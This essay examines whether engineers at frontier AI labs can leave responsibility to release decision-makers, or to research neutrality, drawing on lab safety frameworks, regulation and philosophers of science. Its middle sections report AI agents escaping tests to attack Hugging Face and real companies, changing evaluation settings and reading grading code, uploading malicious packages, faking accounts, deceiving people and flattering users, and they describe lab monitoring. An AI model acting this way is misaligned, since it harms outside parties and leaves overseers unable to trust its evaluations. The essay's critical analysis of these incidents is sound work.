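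Some readers of Saunders's proposal thought it was too broad. One worried that a company that answers to everybody will be held to the crudest standards its audience shares, and might do better to answer to a small group that examines its conduct closely. Such a group might well judge a model better than the public could, but Estlund's objection to rule by the wise still applies, because someone has to choose the group, and a lab that chooses its own judges gains little authority over anyone else.

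Real consent from the public would be the best justification a lab could offer to people who never dealt with it, but nobody has asked them for it. The nearest thing in the United States is an election. Swenson reports that President Trump has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, while Congress has stopped short of regulating them. An elected president's decision to leave safety to the companies has some democratic standing, and a lab that follows it isn't defying the public. But voters chose him for many reasons, and a general policy of leaving companies alone doesn't amount to a decision that a particular danger is acceptable.

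### Outside oversight

Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra and deserves credit for it, but he finds it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was left to the company. OpenAI has strong financial reasons to release the best model, and even if it keeps behaving sensibly, its competitors may be tempted to release theirs while it waits. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

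One reader replied that only the company that created a model can decide not to release it. The reader is right, because OpenAI needs no one's authority to keep a model back, just as the quarry owner needs none to leave the stone in the ground. Jackson's argument applies better to the models that OpenAI does release. It should also extend to training and internal use, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests.

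An outside body could give a lab more legitimacy than any other source if it represents the people at risk, gets the information it needs and can forbid the lab's actions. Existing law partly meets these conditions. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. The Commission therefore has real power, which it exercises on behalf of a large public, but a company doesn't need its approval before releasing a model.

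Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits are welcome because they can make a lab's promises more credible, but finding that a company followed its own procedures doesn't show that the public should accept the remaining risk. The assessors whom some labs have let inside also have limited power, since they can report on a model but can't forbid its release.

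Secrecy also limits how much these laws can inform public debate. California's public records law doesn't cover reports of safety incidents or labs' assessments of the catastrophic risks of internal use. New York has the same exemptions, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Both states will publish anonymised summaries. The secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of how a model broke into a hospital's computer systems could help someone repeat it. But voters will often have to judge the labs without the most important evidence.

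A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would go much further. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), and some violations could bring up to twenty years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, so they evidently don't think their employers should have the final say.

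Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has traits the bill would prohibit. The worry is understandable, because the sponsors' definition includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. But the bill's system of federal approval matters most for the builder's claim, and it doesn't depend on that definition. If a competent agency had examined a model, heard the engineer's objections and approved the release, she would be in a position much like Jason's. The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass.

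### Whether this asks too much of a company

Hardly any employer could pass these tests. The public doesn't elect a car company's directors, and its cars will kill pedestrians who never agreed to the risk. Yet an assembly-line worker doesn't need a theory of legitimate authority to justify doing her job. If most lawful work is no better justified than an engineer's work at a frontier lab, it seems unfair to hold the engineer to a higher standard.

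The comparison shows that most workers don't need a role permission. Fitting a car door isn't wrong to begin with, because cars are very useful, each one adds only a little danger, and pedestrians mostly benefit from living in a society with cars. Drivers also have licences and insurance. When an industry can do more damage, the public usually keeps more control over the decision. For example, Linda Keen, as head of Canada's nuclear safety regulator, could keep a reactor shut even though hospitals wanted its isotopes. An engineer whose model is no more dangerous than a car can also say that her work isn't wrong to begin with, but the pretraining engineer suspects that her model is far more dangerous.

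A better version of the reply is that legitimacy comes in degrees. Lefkowitz reports that Applbaum uses the council that took power in Libya during the 2011 uprising to show that no government can be legitimate from the start. It has to become legitimate over time, as its procedures develop and more people come to count as members. A lab could become more legitimate in a similar way. If it publishes its risk assessments, supports binding rules and stops when a regulator objects, its decisions deserve more deference than those of a lab that does none of this.

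Partial legitimacy can support deference when a mistake would be limited and fixable. An engineer may reasonably accept her lab's decision about which requests a model should refuse, or about releasing a coding tool that she thinks needed another month of testing. Estlund's range of error suggests why this doesn't extend to every decision. If even a fair trial can't authorise every punishment, a weaker procedure should presumably authorise less. The quarry worker could let the owner decide on a blast that might crack a window, as long as he will pay to replace it. She would need much more than his approval, and probably more than the council's, before setting off a blast that might bring the hillside down on the village.

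## Who decides on release inside frontier labs

The builder's claim is partly factual. An engineer who says that others decide on deployment implies that someone at her company examines a model before anyone uses it and can hold it back. Outsiders can check much of this, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published their procedures for dangerous models. The engineer is right that others decide on release to customers, since a few senior people make that decision at each lab. Her claim is much weaker for training, testing and internal use, where several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened.

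### The written procedures

OpenAI's staff test major new models for three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the results go to a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders, which judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or his delegate then decides. He can reject the group's advice or act without it, so the group cannot "filibuster" a decision. He or his delegate also appoints the group's chair and members for one-year terms. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

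OpenAI's framework covers only very large harms, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people. A model that reaches its High threshold needs safeguards before release. One that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards.

Anthropic's procedure centres on Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, in-house experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the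 directors, afterwards. The board and the trust must approve a report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose. That exception is well chosen, because a lab in a race can nearly always argue that its competitors are worse. Since April, according to the policy's record of changes (Anthropic, 2026), the trust can also request an outside review of a report and approve the reviewers.

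Google DeepMind is vaguer about who decides. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), a model that has reached a dangerous level of ability can be released only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google (2026) says that a Launch Review forum approves the lab's model releases, complemented by a council of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new version overall but calls its governance section thin and objects that the lab still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

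| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Internal teams, sometimes with outside testers | In-house experts, sometimes with outside reviewers | Internal teams, with outside experts as needed |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | The experts who draft the Risk Report | Not specified |
| Who decides | Chief executive or his delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Launch Review forum |
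| Who can overrule | The board | Board and trust must approve some reports; they hear of the rest afterwards | Not specified |
| Internal deployment | Major new agents; extra safeguards for large-scale use of models with High cyber ability | Models much riskier than earlier ones, though the analysis may come up to 30 days after Anthropic identifies the risk | High-risk uses, for dangers from the model itself but not for misuse by staff |
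| Further training | Halt at Critical until safeguards exist | Officer approves relevant decisions; promises to delay depend on competitors | Protection of the model against theft, but no other safeguards required |

At OpenAI, the power to stop a release belongs to the chief executive, not to the people who study the evidence most closely. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a stronger position on paper, deciding jointly with the chief executive. But neither arrangement resembles a court, and an engineer who relies on either is relying mostly on the good sense of one or two executives.

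Anthropic has also loosened its rules. Before February 2026, its policy committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because it worries about less careful competitors. It can still pause whenever it thinks best, but an engineer can no longer read the policy as a promise to stop at a certain level of danger. OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but it must say so publicly, stay more careful than the competitor and judge that the overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully.

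OpenAI's framework is already out of date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists. If the Financial Times is right, an engineer at OpenAI would need to find out who now does the testing that the framework depends on.

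### Two releases that went differently

OpenAI has shown that it can withhold a model. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The announcement came the day before OpenAI's developer conference, where a new model would have been useful to show. Jackson is unconvinced by the suspicion that the company wanted publicity, partly because investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

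Deception isn't one of the three abilities OpenAI's framework tracks, although it weakens any claim that a capable model is safe. So whoever made this decision seems to have used judgment and not just compared scores with thresholds. That should reassure an engineer, because the framework may not track the next danger either.

The decision cancelled only one release. Jackson reports that OpenAI will keep using the same base model, the product of pretraining, to make future versions of GPT-6, so a pretraining engineer who had worked on it would still see her contribution carried forward. On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published results for GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models and created fake identities to deceive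 software developers. It often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. OpenAI may have had good reasons to release it anyway, but an engineer can't assume that testers found nothing alarming in a released model.

An earlier case went worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, praised bad ideas and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its standard tests had gone well and users in a trial had liked the update, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The release process had no test for flattery, so OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results. It relied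 on the results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

By 2026 OpenAI apparently had tests for the behaviour that worried it, and it acted on the results before release. That looks like progress, although two cases can't show how often the process succeeds. The GPT-4o mistake was also easy to correct, because restoring the previous version stopped the flattery. Withdrawing a model does much less good after it has helped someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers.

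### Harm before anyone decides on release

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to attack computer systems when they broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI would score the test. OpenAI has also said, in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), that five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

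The barriers meant to separate the agents from each other and from outside systems had failed. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had also fallen short, because it had concentrated on the work it thought riskiest and hadn't monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. The incident harmed an outside company, and it could also have damaged the release process. If agents can change an evaluation's settings or read its grading code, the people who later decide on release may be relying on results that mean very little.

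Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents between 30 July and 9 September, in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases, but it concluded that the models had behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Google confirmed that one of its models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

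Moving the tests out of the labs wouldn't remove the problem. The AI Security Institute has no model to sell, but its staff lost control of a test in July. They were testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual protections against cyberattacks. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute believes no harm resulted.

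No release committee could have prevented these incidents, because nobody was deciding on a release when they happened. The builder's claim assumes that engineers first make something harmless in itself and other people then decide whether to release it. That fairly describes a new drug, which does nothing until a patient swallows it, but not an agent that can use a computer, because training and testing an agent often mean letting it act. The decisions that mattered in July were about how to isolate a test, what to connect it to and who would watch it, and researchers and engineers deal with those questions every day.

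OpenAI has since moved some of its checks to an earlier stage. It paused part of its training for two weeks, and in August it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. It also introduced automatic monitoring of training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. An engineer on one of those research teams can hardly say that the decision belongs to others, because she helps decide whether the work should pause.

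OpenAI also had to apply its own rule about Critical models. On 7 August it determined that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and on 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had. Under the framework, OpenAI should have halted development until it had specified suitable safeguards. Instead, it set stricter requirements and let each part of the work resume once it met them, while much of the work stayed on hold. An engineer who had relied on the word "halt" might have expected more. A defender can say that the rule ought to work this way, because the halt was supposed to last only until the safeguards existed. But OpenAI was writing the standard while judging whether it had met it, with an expensive model waiting.

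OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, argued that labs should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those engineers prepare for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that AI models are harder to reason about. By November, OpenAI had set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment in *Managing frontier AI risk*. These are the right stages to separate. Engineers will learn whether the safeguards work from incidents over the next year or two, or from their absence.

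### What reaches the people who decide

A good release decision depends on good information, much of which starts with the engineers. The labs give staff some ways to follow how that information is used. An OpenAI employee may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. Anthropic shares its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with its regular staff. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and can bypass the responsible officer when they do. Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. An engineer who has these rights but never uses them cannot easily defend her work by saying that she trusted the process.

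Outsiders can sometimes see problems that a lab's own staff would rather overlook. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

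These arrangements are an improvement, because assessors with different methods may catch what every internal reviewer misses. The comparison with banks is a little generous, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas the assessors are inside the labs by invitation. METR's position would be much stronger if a law required the lab to give it access.

About a month before it announced those agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting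 its own interests before safety. Korbak recalled being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was the job.

The published facts don't show who is right. A lab that keeps dangerous models must be able to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, including people who work on safety. But if Korbak's account is accurate, a researcher lost his job over how he told an outside evaluator things the evaluator needed to know. The three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If their former colleagues have become more careful about what they write down, the people who decide on release will learn less, even if the dismissals were justified. OpenAI could limit this by telling its staff precisely what they may discuss with an outside evaluator and how.

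### How the labs score

By the five conditions for relying on someone else, the labs do considerably better on release than on everything that comes before it.

| Condition | Release to customers | Training, testing and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has the task | Yes at all three labs | Partly at OpenAI and Anthropic, least at Google DeepMind |
| Competence | Partly | Partly |
| Information | Fairly good at Anthropic, in doubt at OpenAI, hard to judge at Google DeepMind | Poor at OpenAI in July 2026, probably better since |
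| Power to act | Yes, though OpenAI's advisers lack it | Yes at OpenAI since August, less clear elsewhere |
| No strong evidence of failure | Mixed | Failed at all three labs in 2026 |

Competence is only partial because the tests are getting harder to interpret. In February Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It also warns in its policy that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis. The evaluators are trying to measure something that may behave differently when they measure it, so these problems don't suggest that they are careless. But an engineer should treat a pass as evidence rather than proof.

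The score for power depends on whom the engineer trusts. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot stop a release, while the chief executive can but has strong commercial reasons to go ahead. GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that those reasons aren't always decisive.

The failures of 2026 count most heavily against the labs. After the summer's break-ins, an engineer at any of the three can't presume that somebody has testing under control, because she already has reason to doubt it. She can come to rely on the checks again, but only because of what has been repaired and how well the repairs work. OpenAI has published some repairs that she can examine. She can also consider that, as Jackson writes, the company seemingly waited weeks to tell Australian officials after its agents accessed government medical data.

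### Which jobs can rely on the checks

A product engineer who builds an application on a released model has the best claim to rely on others' judgment. She usually knows less than the evaluators about whether the model could help with a biological weapon, and the labs have people who work on that question full time. But she can't leave smaller harms to them. OpenAI's framework only covers harms that reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so it wouldn't cover a product that encourages lonely users to give up on their friends. Google's framework wouldn't have settled whether to sign the Pentagon contract either, since it deals with what a model can do and not with who the customer is.

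A post-training engineer has a weaker excuse for leaving release decisions to others, because the evaluators are partly checking her own choices. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's training to make more use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later came to think that this had weakened the signals that limited flattery. The people who made that change were well placed to guess that training a model to please users might make it flatter them. An engineer in their position can reasonably let others decide on release, but only after she has told them what she changed and what might go wrong. If they have no test for that problem, she should ask for one.

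If a lab's evaluators find that a finished model is deceptive or dangerous, there is a fair chance that the executives will keep it from customers. The pretraining engineer can give that some weight, and she has more evidence for it than she would have had a few years ago. But the decision about release doesn't cover the weeks when her colleagues turn her base model into an agent, give it tools and test what it can do. Before she makes the next model more capable, she therefore needs to know how the lab will isolate it, who will monitor it and whether they can stop a run without asking permission. She doesn't have to do that work herself, but if nobody can tell her who does, she is still partly responsible for the danger, even though others decide on deployment.

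Engineers who build the test environments, set their internet connections or answer the alarms can't use the builder's claim, that the decision belonged to someone else, for the incidents of 2026. Someone made the configuration mistake that connected Claude to real systems, and for that test, connecting to the internet was the decision to let the model out. The mistake was probably an ordinary slip, and the person may deserve very little blame for it, especially if the lab gave nobody the job of checking. But that excuse would depend on what the person knew and how the lab had organised the work, not on who made the decision.

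## The argument that research is neutral and responsibility begins with use

A pretraining engineer could admit that her lab's checks are poor and still deny that the harm has much to do with her. She might say that, like a chemist who discovers a new reaction, she makes something general and other people choose what to do with it. This defence appeals to the nature of research, so it would work even at a lab that had no right to assign roles and had nobody sensible approving its releases. University of Waterloo's *When should innovation take an ethical pause* (2014) quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on scientists who say "I just develop the technology" and leave its use to society.

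The argument has four steps:

1. Knowledge and general tools have no purpose built into them.
2. They do harm only when somebody chooses a harmful use.
3. Researchers don't choose those uses and can't predict them.
4. So researchers answer for the quality of their work, and users answer for the harm.

The first three premises don't depend on the researcher's role, since an amateur working in a garage could claim the same. Her role matters only in the conclusion, which makes her responsible for doing good research and leaves everything else to others. If the premises are true, she hardly needs a role permission, because contributing to a harm that nobody could have predicted isn't usually wrong.

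### Bridgman, Oppenheimer and Wiener

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist and Nobel Prize winner, defended scientists' freedom from social responsibility in 1947, when the atomic bomb was troubling many of his colleagues. In a passage that Douglas (2003) quotes in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, he described the understanding of nature as a challenge to "the utmost capacity in us" and called artificial limits on scientists' tools or subjects "unthinkable". Douglas takes him to be asking that scientists be free to decide the direction of their own work and free from having to consider its consequences outside science. He thought the knowledge they produced was valuable enough that society should give up its other claims on them.

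A person can be free to choose what to work on without being free to ignore the consequences. A novelist chooses her own subjects, but she should still think about whether a character will reveal a friend's secret.

In a later essay, *Some of the broader implications of science*, Bridgman wrote that technology increases our power over our surroundings and each other, and that "it is up to us" whether we use it well. That fits the neutrality argument. But he also noticed that the time between a discovery and its application was getting shorter, because more people were working on applications and competing to find them first. This makes it harder to maintain that researchers can't predict uses, because a scientist may have a good idea of how people will use her discovery within a year, even if nobody expects her to foresee its uses in forty years.

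J. Robert Oppenheimer (1948), in *Physics in the Contemporary World*, took a similar position with less optimism. He had led the scientists who built the atomic bomb, and he thought no scientist could evaluate what his research would eventually do for other people, except that sound research would produce knowledge. He didn't object to scientists taking responsibility for the results of their work, but he thought this had achieved very little and always would. At worst, it gave them a pretext for meddling in fields they knew nothing about. He thought their true responsibility was to "the integrity and vigor" of their science and to communicating what they found. He added that it would be "tragic naivete" to expect that fulfilling this responsibility would ensure good uses.

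In the same lecture Oppenheimer said that the physicists "have known sin". He explained that they felt responsible because the physics of the bomb had come directly from their laboratories and journals, and because they had suggested the weapon and largely brought it about. A physicist who studied the atomic nucleus in the early 1930s may have had no idea where the work would lead, but the people who built the bomb knew what they were making. So his point about prediction applies much better to the early research than to the wartime project.

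His worry about competence applies more widely. A physicist's knowledge of neutrons doesn't make her an authority on foreign policy, and a pretraining engineer may know very little about how hospitals work. That is a reason for the engineer not to take charge of how society uses AI, but she can still ask what her own work is likely to do.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician known for his work on cybernetics, reached the opposite conclusion in the same year as Bridgman. He wrote in a letter, quoted by Ruster in *Responsible AI Practices* (2025), that he didn't expect to publish any more work "which may do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists". His stated aim was not to participate in "the bombing or poisoning of defenseless peoples". He could achieve that by himself, even if, as Oppenheimer could have replied, one man's silence would make little difference to the armed forces.

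### Neutral facts and working models

The claim that knowledge has no built-in purpose is most plausible for a bare fact about nature. Forge, a philosopher of science, points out in *Outcomes of Scientific Research* (2008) that the radium in an atomic clock is the same element that Marie and Pierre Curie studied for its own sake. A clockmaker likewise relies on the relation between a pendulum's length and its swing that Galileo investigated. Forge concludes that pure and applied research differ in context, meaning whatever gives a project its aims, rather than in content. Enrico Fermi's self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in 1942 confirmed important theoretical work and was also the first step towards manufacturing plutonium. Forge thinks that in a different period Fermi would have published the result in a scholarly journal first.

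Pretraining at first seemed to Coxon to resemble ordinary mathematics. If Forge is right, an engineer can't show that her work is innocent by pointing to that resemblance. She also has to ask why her employer pays for the work. Forge describes what policymakers call strategic basic research, which has no specific product in view but is funded because the area looks promising for applications. Pretraining research seems to fit this description. The engineer may have no particular use in mind, but her company buys the computing power because it expects customers to find many uses.

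Forge also rejects the idea that discovering the truth is always good. He argues that even if the experimenters at Auschwitz and Ping Fang had followed impeccable methods, this would have done nothing to offset what they did to their victims. He thinks whether something is good depends on how it affects beings whose interests matter. Robert Koch's discovery of the bacterium that causes tuberculosis led to treatments, while nuclear physics led to the bomb. Because science is neither wholly good nor wholly bad, scientists have to consider each case to decide whether to continue.

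A trained model is something people built rather than a fact they discovered, and some models now act on their own. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish between choosing a goal, which the human user does, and choosing the means, which users leave to an AI agent. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, didn't begin with a person deciding to misuse a neutral tool. When an agent does something no user chose, the people who could have prevented it are mainly those who trained, tested and deployed the agent.

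### Douglas on role and general responsibilities

Douglas agrees with Bridgman that scientists have special responsibilities to science. They should report their data honestly, share important results, answer valid criticism, review each other's work and train their successors. But like everyone else, they also have a general responsibility not to be reckless or negligent. She takes her definitions from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A reckless person knowingly creates an unreasonable risk, and a negligent person creates one without realising it, when they should have. A farmer who burns the brush off a dry field without thinking about how to control the fire is negligent. If he thinks about it, decides not to care and lights the match, he is reckless.

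Roles usually add to people's responsibilities. A new parent acquires duties to her child and keeps the ones she already had. Douglas accepts that a role can occasionally remove a responsibility, as when a defence lawyer keeps quiet about a client's past crimes. She argues that the lawyer may do this only because the legal system is rigidly organised and gives other people the job of uncovering crime. Scientists have no comparable arrangement, so their duty to do good science doesn't cancel their duty to avoid foreseeable harm. It could do so only if someone else fully took over the duty to avoid harm.

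Taking over all of scientists' general responsibility would be an enormous job, because overseers would have to follow the research at every stage, with the power to change it. Scientists make many important choices during a project, when they adjust a method or interpret their data, and the published report may not mention these choices. An ethics board that examines a proposal once can't foresee them. Douglas (2021), in *Scientific freedom and social responsibility*, adds that institutions designed much of their research oversight around an outdated view of what scientists owe society. Under constant oversight, scientists would lose the autonomy that Bridgman wanted to protect. Douglas concludes that they must either accept the general responsibility or give up most of their freedom.

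Douglas's best example is the test of the first plutonium bomb. Well before the test, scientists on the project worried that the explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end human life. The physicist Hans Bethe investigated and found that this was impossible. Douglas asks who else could have foreseen the danger and worked out that there was nothing to fear. Biologists later did something similar when they paused their work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, to consider its risks.

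An engineer at a frontier lab has less autonomy than the scientists Douglas has in mind, since a manager may choose her projects and the company owns the results. But having less autonomy may not relieve her of the duty to think about harm, because a manager who sets a target for training efficiency and asks about nothing else hasn't taken over that duty.

Politi (2024), in *The collective responsibilities of science*, suggests that scientists can reconcile their duties to knowledge and to society collectively, with different groups holding different responsibilities. Douglas also allows some sharing of responsibility, so a lab can reasonably divide training and safety between teams, as long as the teams tell each other what they notice.

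Douglas thinks that scientists should continue the vast majority of research programmes, and that taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is unreasonable. A driver may speed through town to get an injured person to hospital, for example, but not for fun. The pretraining engineer already suspects the danger, so she is being reckless if the risk is unreasonable. To find out whether it is, she has to weigh the next model's possible benefits to people against its possible harms, which the neutrality argument was supposed to spare her from doing.

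### How far a researcher can see

Forge's book *The Responsible Scientist* begins with the common view that people are responsible only for what they intend, according to a review of the same title by Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir. He extends this responsibility to what they foresee, and then to what they failed to foresee but were in a position to know. He thinks every scientist is in a position to know that science affects people. Scientists now move between universities, companies and governments, and the grants they depend on often come with statements about the good the research will do. A scientist therefore has a poor excuse if she says she never thought anyone might use her results.

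Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued that nobody can predict what researchers will find or what will come of it. Forge rejects the claim about findings because researchers rely on the predictable behaviour of atoms and viruses, and generally expect their results to fit an established theory. He is more sympathetic to the claim about outcomes. Patent applicants have to foresee some use for their inventions, but when several lines of research come together in a genuine innovation, the outcome can surprise everyone. Einstein regarded E = mc² as a peculiarity and never expected anyone to confirm it, which took some thirty-five years. Forge concludes that scientists can sometimes, but not always, see where their work will lead.

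The reviewers find this conclusion soft, though it seems about as firm as the facts allow. Their stronger objection is that Forge considers scientists in isolation, without the pressure to meet objectives, the competition for resources and the concealment of information that shape real research. How much an engineer can know depends partly on what her lab shows her. If the lab hides an alarming test result, she isn't to blame for not knowing about it, though she may be if she could have asked and didn't. Forge allows that acting in a corporate role mitigates blame "to a degree", but he holds that she still bears some responsibility because she chose the role more or less freely.

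A capabilities researcher is less able than most researchers to claim that her results surprised her, because she is trying to make the model more capable and measures whether she has succeeded. She may not know which new abilities the model will gain, but she should expect some.

### A tool with a thousand uses

The more uses a tool has, the more likely it is that at least one will be harmful. The makers of a general-purpose model therefore have reason to expect some harmful use even though they can't foresee every use, which weakens the argument from unpredictability.

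Suppose that each kind of use has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a serious harm within a year, and that these chances are independent. If the tool has ten kinds of use, the chance of at least one serious harm is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5 per cent. If it has a thousand, the chance is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, which is more than 99 per cent. Anyone who tried to name the harmful use in advance would probably be wrong, but anyone who predicted that there would be one would almost certainly be right. (The figures are invented, and real uses aren't independent. One good safeguard may prevent many kinds of misuse, and one way around it may allow them all. This makes a year without any serious harm more likely than the calculation suggests, and a year with many of them more likely too.)

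Foreseeing some harm isn't enough to make the work wrong. A company that sells millions of kitchen knives knows that somebody will use one to stab a neighbour. Selling them is still acceptable because cooks need knives, one knife can do limited damage, and an attacker without a new knife could easily find an old one. An engineer can defend a model in the same way if the worst harm people can do with it is limited and it adds little to what they could already do. If she thinks it could let one person shut down the computers of fifty hospitals, she can't defend it by comparing it to a knife.

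A researcher who can predict only the general kind of harm can take only general precautions. She can't warn a particular hospital, but she can tell the people who test the model that a new training method has made it much better at programming, so that they look more closely at what it can do to a network.

### From a theorem to a named customer

The strength of the neutrality argument depends on what the researcher has made. One example is a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which let anyone with suitable hardware run and change the model.

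| What the researcher produces | Can she foresee harm? | Can she or her employer control it? | How close is it to use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published theorem | Usually not | Only before publication | Far, since others must find an application and build it |
| Released weights | Some misuse is nearly certain, but not by whom | Mostly before release | Near, since others can run the model at once |
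| A pretraining run | Stronger abilities in general, but few particular harms | Yes, as long as the lab keeps the model secure | In between, though tests can already do harm |
| Post-training for a named customer | Often in some detail | Yes, over the model's behaviour, but less over the customer's | Very near |

The mathematician who proves a theorem has the best claim to neutrality. But she may lose that claim if the theorem makes dangerous models cheaper to train, because its uses are then easy to see and other labs can adopt the method within weeks. Forge's example of Fermi suggests that whether a result could appear in a journal doesn't settle what its author should have considered.

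Releasing a model's weights ends the developer's control over them at a known moment. A year later, she may say truthfully that she can't stop anyone from misusing the copies, but she or her employer chose to give up control when they could have kept it. A farmer who lights a fire he can't put out doesn't escape blame by pointing out that it is now beyond his control. The developer therefore has to think about misuse before the release, though this isn't a decisive objection to releasing weights, which can do a great deal of good.

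A pretraining engineer can say that her lab still has the model and may decide not to sell it. But she can't choose which abilities to improve as precisely as she might like. A better base model may help both the team working on medicine and the team testing cyberattacks, and the improvement may carry over to every later version.

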